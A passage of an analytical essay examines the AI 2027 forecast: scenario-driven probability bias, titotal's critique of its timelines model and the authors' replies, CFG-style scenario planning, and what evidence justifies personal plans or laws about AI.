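Looking for plot holes also counts against some kinds of future more than others. Tversky and Kahneman warn that scenarios favour outcomes that follow from a series of likely steps, such as the success of a careful plan, over equally probable outcomes that could come about in many unlikely ways, such as the plan's failure. AI 2027 dropped an ending with a longer slowdown because no version of it seemed realistic. That is a good reason to reject each version that was tried. But if a long slowdown could happen in twenty independent ways, each with a 2% chance, an author who examined them one at a time would find each implausible, even though the chance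 of at least one happening would be about 33% (1 − 0.98²⁰).

Kokotajlo's better argument is that scenarios raise new questions. He told Collier that he thought to ask how chatbots would come to see themselves and their place in the world only because he had reached that point in the 2021 story. Tversky and Kahneman agree that scenarios can stimulate the imagination and show that an outcome is feasible. They also accept that a more detailed forecast, such as 6 to 9% inflation rather than 3 to 12%, can be more useful even though it is less likely to be right. But they object to using scenarios as the main way of estimating probabilities.

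### Consequences for AI scenarios

No one appears to have published a controlled experiment on how AI scenarios affect readers' probability estimates. The older experiments make it likely that AI 2027 raises many readers' estimates by more than its evidence justifies, but they can't show by how much. Most of their subjects read a sentence or two or briefly imagined something, whereas AI 2027 is a long document with research supplements and many critics. Its length could strengthen the effect, or give sceptical readers more to object to.

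A fairly simple experiment could test whether AI 2027's storytelling affects readers' probability estimates. Researchers could randomly assign people to read AI 2027, an equally detailed scenario of slow progress, a plain list of AI 2027's claims and evidence, or nothing about AI. Everyone would then estimate the chance of superintelligence by a given date. If the story shifted estimates much more than the list did, the difference would be due to the storytelling. Asking again a few months later would show whether the effect lasted.

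Authors can reduce the problem now by including rival scenarios that are as detailed as the original and differ from it from the beginning. AI 2027's two endings share the same history up to the committee's vote, so they offer no detailed alternative to automated coding in early 2027. A sceptic's two-page summary would not balance AI 2027 either, because the shorter description would attract less support. Opposite scenarios can make each other seem more extreme, so it would also help to ask people for probabilities before they read anything and to have different people judge each scenario.

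Forecasters should also give probabilities for the parts of a story and for the whole, preferably as counts. A forecaster might imagine 100 possible futures and decide that a company automates coding by the end of 2028 in 40 of them. Superintelligence follows within a year in 15 of those 40, and China has also stolen the model in 10 of the 15. The count cannot rise as the story gains details. The forecaster should then estimate separately how many of the 100 futures contain superintelligence by the end of 2029 by any route. An answer of 12 would contradict the earlier 15, so one of the two would have to change. Tversky and Kahneman tested this kind of counting with questions about men in a health survey. Possible futures are harder to count than people, so the method may prevent fewer errors in AI forecasts, but it takes only a few minutes.

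## What standard of evidence a scenario should meet

A forecaster can get a probability by counting futures, but people can still disagree about how good the evidence must be before anyone uses that probability. *A deep critique of AI 2027’s bad timeline models* (titotal, 2025) listed the faults in the timelines model. Lifland and Kokotajlo replied that their core conclusion, that superhuman coders by 2027 were "a serious possibility", still held.

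They didn't put a number on "serious". Lifland's revised models gave a 25 to 40% chance of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027. FutureSearch's 80% interval started in 2027, which implies roughly 10%. Peter Wildeford, who made his own forecast from METR's data, put less than 10% on 2027. Whether 10% or 40% is serious depends on what someone plans to do about it, and much of the dispute over standards comes from people wanting to use forecasts for different purposes.

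### Validation first

As a physicist, titotal wants a model to have a strong conceptual justification, or to match existing data, before anyone uses it to make decisions. He thinks AI 2027's timelines model meets neither condition. He objects to people combining rough models with science fiction about AI, promoting the result as rigorous research and basing life decisions on it, which he says he has seen happen. He accepts science fiction about AI on its own, and rough models as an intellectual exercise.

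Lifland and Kokotajlo agree that more validation would be good, but say that nobody can yet validate every part of a model that includes all the important factors. This is a strong reply, because leaving a factor out is also an assumption. Anyone who extends METR's trend at a constant rate assumes that AI's help with research will never change that rate, and past data can't support this assumption because AI gave so little help before 2025. titotal answers that a modeller who adds a factor has to know how large it is and how it interacts with the others. Lifland and Kokotajlo's model also leaves out important factors such as the supply of training data, economic growth and regulation. Because there are so few data points, titotal prefers METR's plain exponential.

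In January 2026 he wrote that METR's exponential had held up for nearly a year and that AI 2027's superexponential growth had not. That overstates how well METR's long-run trend held up, since Claude Opus 4.5's time horizon was about twice what the trend predicted. A faster exponential does fit, but over nine months it is almost indistinguishable from the superexponential curve.

Even if METR's trend were well tested, it would not show how close transformative AI is. David Mathers, a commenter on the critique, thought that whether AI reached a year-long horizon in three years or seven mattered less than what reaching it would mean. Transformative AI might then be near, or it might still be 20 years away.

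The claim about 2027 fails titotal's standard because, in April 2025, nobody had tested any model that connects time horizons to a superhuman coder. A confident claim that 2027 was out of the question would fail for the same reason, and titotal largely accepts this. He offers no rival model because he thinks his own would be shaky too and that precise yearly forecasts only make people overconfident. He does say he is confident that AI can't set off an explosion in its own abilities through better software alone, but he doesn't defend that belief in the critique, though it bears directly on AI 2027.

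### The least bad model

Lifland and Kokotajlo describe their timelines model as the "least bad" one available. They published it so that readers could see where the estimates came from and others could correct it or build on it. The critique by titotal is evidence that this works, since having the code let him find the faults. An intuition can't be checked that way. Ben West, another commenter, asked which better model people should use instead. Anyone who rejects this model still has to make decisions, usually based on a hunch that nobody has examined.

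A commenter called JWS replied that a bad formal model can be worse than none, and gave two examples. The first was *Growth in a Time of Debt*, an economics paper that left about five of its 20 or so countries out of an average because of a spreadsheet error. JWS remembers people using the paper to justify austerity in Europe. The second was the economist Paul Samuelson's prediction that the Soviet economy would inevitably overtake the American one.

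Samuelson was less definite than that. The 1961 edition of his textbook put the overtaking between 1984 and 1997, and the 1980 edition moved it to between 2002 and 2012. The example is still useful because the arithmetic behind such a date is simple but very sensitive to the assumed growth rates. An economy half the size of its rival that grows 6% a year while the rival grows 3% catches up in 24 years. If its true growth rate is 4%, it needs 72. A reader who only vaguely knew that the Soviet economy was growing fast may well have been less wrong than one who remembered the date.

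A model does this kind of harm when people trust it more than they would trust the guesses inside it. Suppose a reader's own estimate of 10% is exactly right and a model gives 40%. If she gives the model a fifth of the weight, her estimate rises to 16%. If the model's graphs impress her and she gives it four-fifths, her estimate rises to 34%. Her Brier score increases in expectation by the square of her error, which is 0.0036 in the first case and 0.058 in the second, 16 times as much.

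West then explained that by "model" he had meant any way of reaching a conclusion, including intuition, which has no special authority either. The disagreement is then mostly about how much weight to give each model. Gregory Lewis, also commenting on titotal, suggested using a wide range of models, including some in which progress slows or stops, and giving AI 2027's very little weight. After Lifland corrected it, the simpler of AI 2027's two models gave about 30% for the end of 2027. If the other models averaged 5%, giving this one a tenth of the weight would produce 7.5%, and half would produce 17.5%. Few people would ignore a 7.5% chance of something so consequential, though a sceptic could reasonably call it small.

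Being the least bad model is a low standard. JWS repeated Thane's remark that nobody should grade models on a curve, and agreed with another critic that the model gives readers who already doubted a near-term intelligence explosion no reason to change their minds. The model's assumptions are clear enough for other people to criticize, but it gives those people little reason to adopt them.

The debt paper also suggests a limit to the case for publishing early. Publishing early lets people find mistakes, but a correction helps only those who hear about it, and AI 2027 had reached a huge audience before titotal looked at the code.

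### Plans that allow for error

titotal recommends plans that are robust to extreme uncertainty about AI, and warns against actions that could "blow up in your face". Lifland said he basically agreed where timelines are concerned, since he thinks long ones are plausible. But he found the advice hard to follow without at least a vague idea of how likely the different futures are, and noted that titotal never says how likely he thinks AGI is by 2030.

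A made-up case shows how much of a forecast such a plan needs. A research charity can rush, by spending its reserves on work that pays off only if a superhuman coder arrives by the end of 2027. It can carry on as before, or do some of each. The numbers stand for how well things turn out:

| Plan | Coder arrives by end of 2027 | Coder arrives later or never |
|---|---|---|
| Rush | 10 | −4 |
| Some of each | 6 | 4 |
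| Carry on | 0 | 5 |

If p is the probability of an early arrival, the three plans are worth 14p − 4, 4 + 2p and 5 − 5p on average. The mixed plan is best for any p between 14% and 67%. Lifland's 25% and 40% both fall in that range, so the charity doesn't need to choose between them. But below 14% it should carry on, so it needs to know whether Wildeford or Lifland is closer to the truth. titotal is therefore right that a good plan doesn't require a precise forecast, though it does require a rough one, as Lifland says.

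The charity could ignore probabilities and choose the plan with the best worst case, which is again the mixed one. But that still depends on a forecast, because someone has to decide which futures are likely enough to include in the table. If the charity left out the early column, it would carry on as before, and if it added a column for an asteroid strike, it might find all its plans equally useless.

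Anthony DiGiovanni, commenting on the critique, objected to using any single probability. When evidence is this ambiguous, he argues, any exact figure is arbitrary, so people should hold a range. In his view, if one option is better under some probabilities in the range and the other is better under others, neither is the better choice overall. Ryan Greenblatt replied that a range wide enough to cover every plausible belief would run nearly from 0 to 1 and leave people unable to choose. He prefers to act on his best estimate, after allowing for the chance that his model is wrong. DiGiovanni doesn't think the ranges have to be so wide, especially for everyday decisions.

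Even a very imprecise forecast can rule out the most drastic option. A range of 5 to 55% for the coder would cover everything from Wildeford's estimate to the figure AI 2027's simpler model gave before Lifland corrected it. With that range, the charity can rule out rushing but can't choose between carrying on and the mixed plan.

### Several futures instead of one

Scenario planners avoid much of this argument because they don't claim to predict. They aim for several futures that are each internally consistent and that differ in ways that matter for a decision, and they succeed if decision-makers choose better, whatever happens. The oil company Shell is the best-known practitioner. CFG used Shell's 2025 energy scenarios as one of its examples because they combine a numerical model of the energy system with stories about how politics or shortages could speed up or slow a technology.

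For its own scenarios, CFG listed 25 factors that could change major decisions about AI and kept nine that were as causally independent as possible. These nine include whether AI can make AI research at least three times as fast, whether one developer is a year ahead of the rest, and whether at least 20 countries sign a binding agreement. Treating each factor as yes or no gives 512 combinations. The team threw out those it thought inconsistent, implausible or irrelevant and grouped the rest into about ten stories. It considered giving each story a likelihood but decided against it.

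The team still relies on forecasts when it discards combinations. CFG ruled out an escalating race between the United States and China without automated AI research, because it thought governments would not make AI a security priority unless AI research was automated. That rule removes 128 combinations, a quarter of the total. If the rule is wrong, policymakers will have no story for a future they may face. CFG also left out futures with powerful, freely downloadable models and no large-scale misuse, because it considered misuse more relevant to policy, not because it thought those futures were unlikely. That choice is sensible for planning, but it means the number of stories containing misuse does not indicate how probable misuse is.

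Some of CFG's details can be checked. Its fastest story has AI scoring 1.21 on the research benchmark RE-Bench at the end of 2025, and its slowest ones have 1 at most. The best actual score was 1.13. If the scores are comparable, 2025 looked more like the fast stories, and a planner could give those more attention without treating any of them as a forecast.

This standard can't justify AI 2027's dates. AI 2027 states predictive accuracy as its goal, and Kokotajlo wrote on the AI Futures Project's blog that the team's top priority is "being correct". Its two endings also can't test a plan against late automation of coding, since both assume an early date. CFG's fast stories aren't independent support for the dates either, because Kokotajlo and Lifland were among the 20 experts who reviewed them, and CFG took its usual upper limits on computing power from AI 2027.

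The scenario has uses that don't depend on its dates. Lunt quotes Alexander as saying that the team wanted the scenario to be concrete enough for people to decide it was totally wrong and write their own version, as Lunt then did. The AI Futures Project has also challenged people to put their policy proposals through "scenario scrutiny", which means writing out in detail how events would go under the policy. The project considers a plan weaker if it works only when a major government or company acts against its own incentives. A reader objected that leaders such as Donald Trump often act on ego or whim. The project answered that the incentive test was a sanity check and that a planner could still argue for an exception.

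Scrutiny of this kind could expose a bad policy even if automated coding is 15 years away. But a defender who answers criticism of the date by saying the scenario is useful for planning can't then cite it as a reason to expect superhuman coders soon.

### Reasons a government can give

Lawmakers may need better evidence than individuals do, because other people bear the consequences of their decisions. Narayanan and Kapoor made this argument about estimates of the risk of human extinction in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), the year before AI 2027 appeared. They say a liberal state should not limit people's freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. An official who stops companies from releasing open models has to justify the decision to the people who lose by it, and can't do so by citing a forecaster's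 feeling that the risk is 10%.

Narayanan and Kapoor see three ways for a forecaster to convince a sceptic. The first is to point to a reference class, a set of similar past events, as insurers do with car accidents. The second is to deduce the probability from a trusted theory. Astronomers can combine the two for asteroids, because they have seen thousands of small impacts and understand the physics that links size to frequency. For extinction by AI, Narayanan and Kapoor find neither similar events nor a theory. That leaves the third way, relying on the forecaster's judgement, and judgements differ enormously. In the 2022 tournament, a quarter of the AI experts put the chance of extinction by 2100 at 12% or more, and another quarter put it at 0.25% or less. The median superforecaster put it at 0.38%.

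They argue that a track record can't show whose judgement to trust about rare events. They imagine one forecaster who always reports the true probability and another who does the same but never goes below 1%. They calculate that it would take about a trillion forecasts to be 95% sure that the first forecaster would get the better Brier score.

That number depends on their assumption that the two people forecast different events, so luck in which events each one gets outweighs the difference in skill. The second forecaster's average penalty is 0.01³/3, or about 0.00000033. The standard deviation of the difference between two scores is about 0.28 on different events and about 0.00006 on the same events. The number of forecasts needed grows with the square of the ratio of that deviation to the penalty. If both people answer the same questions, about 100,000 would be enough. Nobody has answered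 that many, so the conclusion still holds, but by a much smaller margin.

The difficulty of testing forecasts of rare events hardly applies to the superhuman coder, where one forecaster might say 30% and another 10%. If one of them is right about such cases, 40 to 60 independent questions that both answer would probably show which, though it is hard to find that many about AI milestones. The record of how fast AI has improved at programming tasks also provides something like a reference class, but there is none for the step from those tasks to replacing a company's programmers. The evidence for the coder was therefore better than the evidence about extinction that Narayanan and Kapoor were criticising, but it still depended on judgement at that step, which was the most important one.

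In the discussion at AI Snake Oil, Narayanan and Kapoor's newsletter, Aryeh Englander replied that if nobody can estimate the risk, nobody can say with confidence that restrictions are unnecessary or would make matters worse. He would look for policies that make sense across a range of estimates. In *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment*, Hickman (2024) argues that putting probabilities on such events is useful in general and can be useful for policy. She discloses that she works for the forecasting site Metaculus.

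Narayanan and Kapoor could answer Englander that the two sides don't have the same burden of proof, since the state needs a reason to restrict people. That is a good rule for ordinary freedoms, but it works less well when one company's choices put everyone else at risk without their consent. The standard of evidence should also depend on how much a law restricts. A duty to report what a new model can do restricts a company little, so it needs much less evidence than a ban on training the model.

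### What readers were led to believe

Narayanan and Kapoor warn that people trust a number more than a verbal judgement because numbers usually come from some sound method. AI 2027 had many numbers, and titotal thinks its combination of a compelling story and seemingly rigorous research may explain why so many people took it seriously. Within weeks, AI 2027 had almost a million visitors, and its authors were giving talks at Harvard and OpenAI. Marcus, in *The “AI 2027” Scenario*, notes that Vice President JD Vance claims to have read it. He calls it a "scary and vivid manifesto", with fancy graphs and big-name authors, and says its flourishes remind him of a thriller.

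A reader of the AI Futures Project's blog summed up Marcus's complaint as narrative masquerading as forecasting. A story in which each event leads naturally to the next shows that its author can connect the events. An equally skilled author could connect them to a different ending, as AI 2027 itself does. Readers also tend to find detailed stories too convincing. One reply is that the team published its evidence alongside the story.

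One way to judge the dispute is to set the story aside and look at the evidence for each prediction. The forecast of a superhuman coder rests on METR's measurements, some arguments about why progress might speed up, and a lot of numbers the forecasters chose by hand. The committee's vote on whether to slow down has almost no support except that it follows plausibly from earlier events in the story. Marcus's complaint is therefore fair about the later chapters and only partly fair about the coder. Because the prose is equally vivid throughout, readers have trouble noticing which parts lack evidence.

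The date caused the most confusion. One reader of the AI Futures Project's blog wrote that Kokotajlo had told everyone there was a year left, or maybe two. Kokotajlo called this uncharitable because the team had always given a range of dates. The reader answered that many people thought the team was highly confident in 2027 because it was best known for that year, and suggested putting an up-to-date forecast on the front page. Kokotajlo is right that the team published a range, but everyone who heard of the scenario saw the year in its title, and far fewer opened the supplement with the probabilities.

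Lifland and Kokotajlo conceded several of titotal's points about presentation. They apologised for the misleading horizon graph and agreed to make clear that their "exponential" case also grows faster than exponentially once AI starts speeding up research. Lifland also apologised for changing the forecast on the website without announcing it. They attributed these problems to a lack of polish rather than malice, and titotal thinks their openness to criticism is genuine.

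They did not concede that they should have waited. One of the authors had joked to titotal that this was what "peak AI forecasting performance" looks like, and titotal replied that if so, perhaps nobody should take forecasting very seriously. One commenter thought it unfair to compare forecasting with physics, because forecasting is inherently "squishy". That excuses the guesses in the model, but not a graph that people mistook for the model's output.

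Another commenter, Jordan Vellón, asked whether rigour mattered at all. He welcomed just about any alarm that went viral, because the whole species was at stake. Kokotajlo can't use that defence, because he puts being correct ahead of reaching people. It is also a poor strategy, because if 2028 arrives without a superhuman coder, people who thought they had been promised one will be harder to warn again.

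### What each use requires

Arepo, a commenter who had looked over titotal's draft, thought it would be reasonable for AI 2027 to argue that people shouldn't dismiss an early date out of hand. He found it much less defensible to argue that safety researchers should shift their timelines substantially because of it, or that a large share of charitable money should move into preparing for 2027. He also worried that governments would use such forecasts to justify more hostility between the United States and China.

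None of the four standards' supporters set out what it would permit for the superhuman coder in April 2025, so some of these entries are inferences:

| Standard | Take it seriously | Give a probability | Change personal plans | Make law |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Validation (titotal) | Yes, as one of many futures | Not with this model | Only if the plan survives being wrong | No |
| Least bad model (Lifland and Kokotajlo) | Yes | Yes, then revise it | Yes, with long timelines in mind | Needs further argument |
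| Scenario planning (CFG) | Yes, beside slower stories | No | Use it to test plans | Use it to test proposals |
| Public justification (Narayanan and Kapoor) | Yes | As research | Yes, a private matter | No |

The first column is the easiest to defend, because the possibility deserved attention even without AI 2027's model. In April 2025, even forecasters who thought the model too aggressive gave 2027 a chance of several per cent, and METR's recent trend, if it continued, would reach Jurkovic's threshold for a superhuman coder in mid-2027.

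The model mattered for estimating the probability, but that estimate was also its weakest part. A range of "between 5 and 40%" was better supported than a single figure from the simulation.

For personal plans, the consequences of being wrong matter more than the exact probability. A precaution that costs $100 is worth taking if it would save more than $1,000 in a scenario with a 10% chance of happening, or more than about $330 in one with a 30% chance. Learning a new skill or keeping more savings in cash could be worthwhile at either probability. Spending a pension could not, because the person would be ruined if the scenario didn't happen, which is the more likely outcome.

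Laws vary just as much in the evidence they need. A real possibility that the scenario is right is nearly enough to justify making AI companies report how much AI is speeding up their research, and the reports would provide evidence that outsiders lacked in April 2025. A halt to training would need support for claims well beyond the arrival of the superhuman coder, including that superintelligence would follow quickly and that a halt would make people safer. Even an accurate date for the superhuman coder would not support those claims. A reader of the AI Futures Project's blog recalled Peter Schiff, an investment broker who correctly warned of the American housing bubble from 2006. Television networks then invited him on constantly, and he used his appearances to call for an end to the Federal Reserve and predict hyperinflation.
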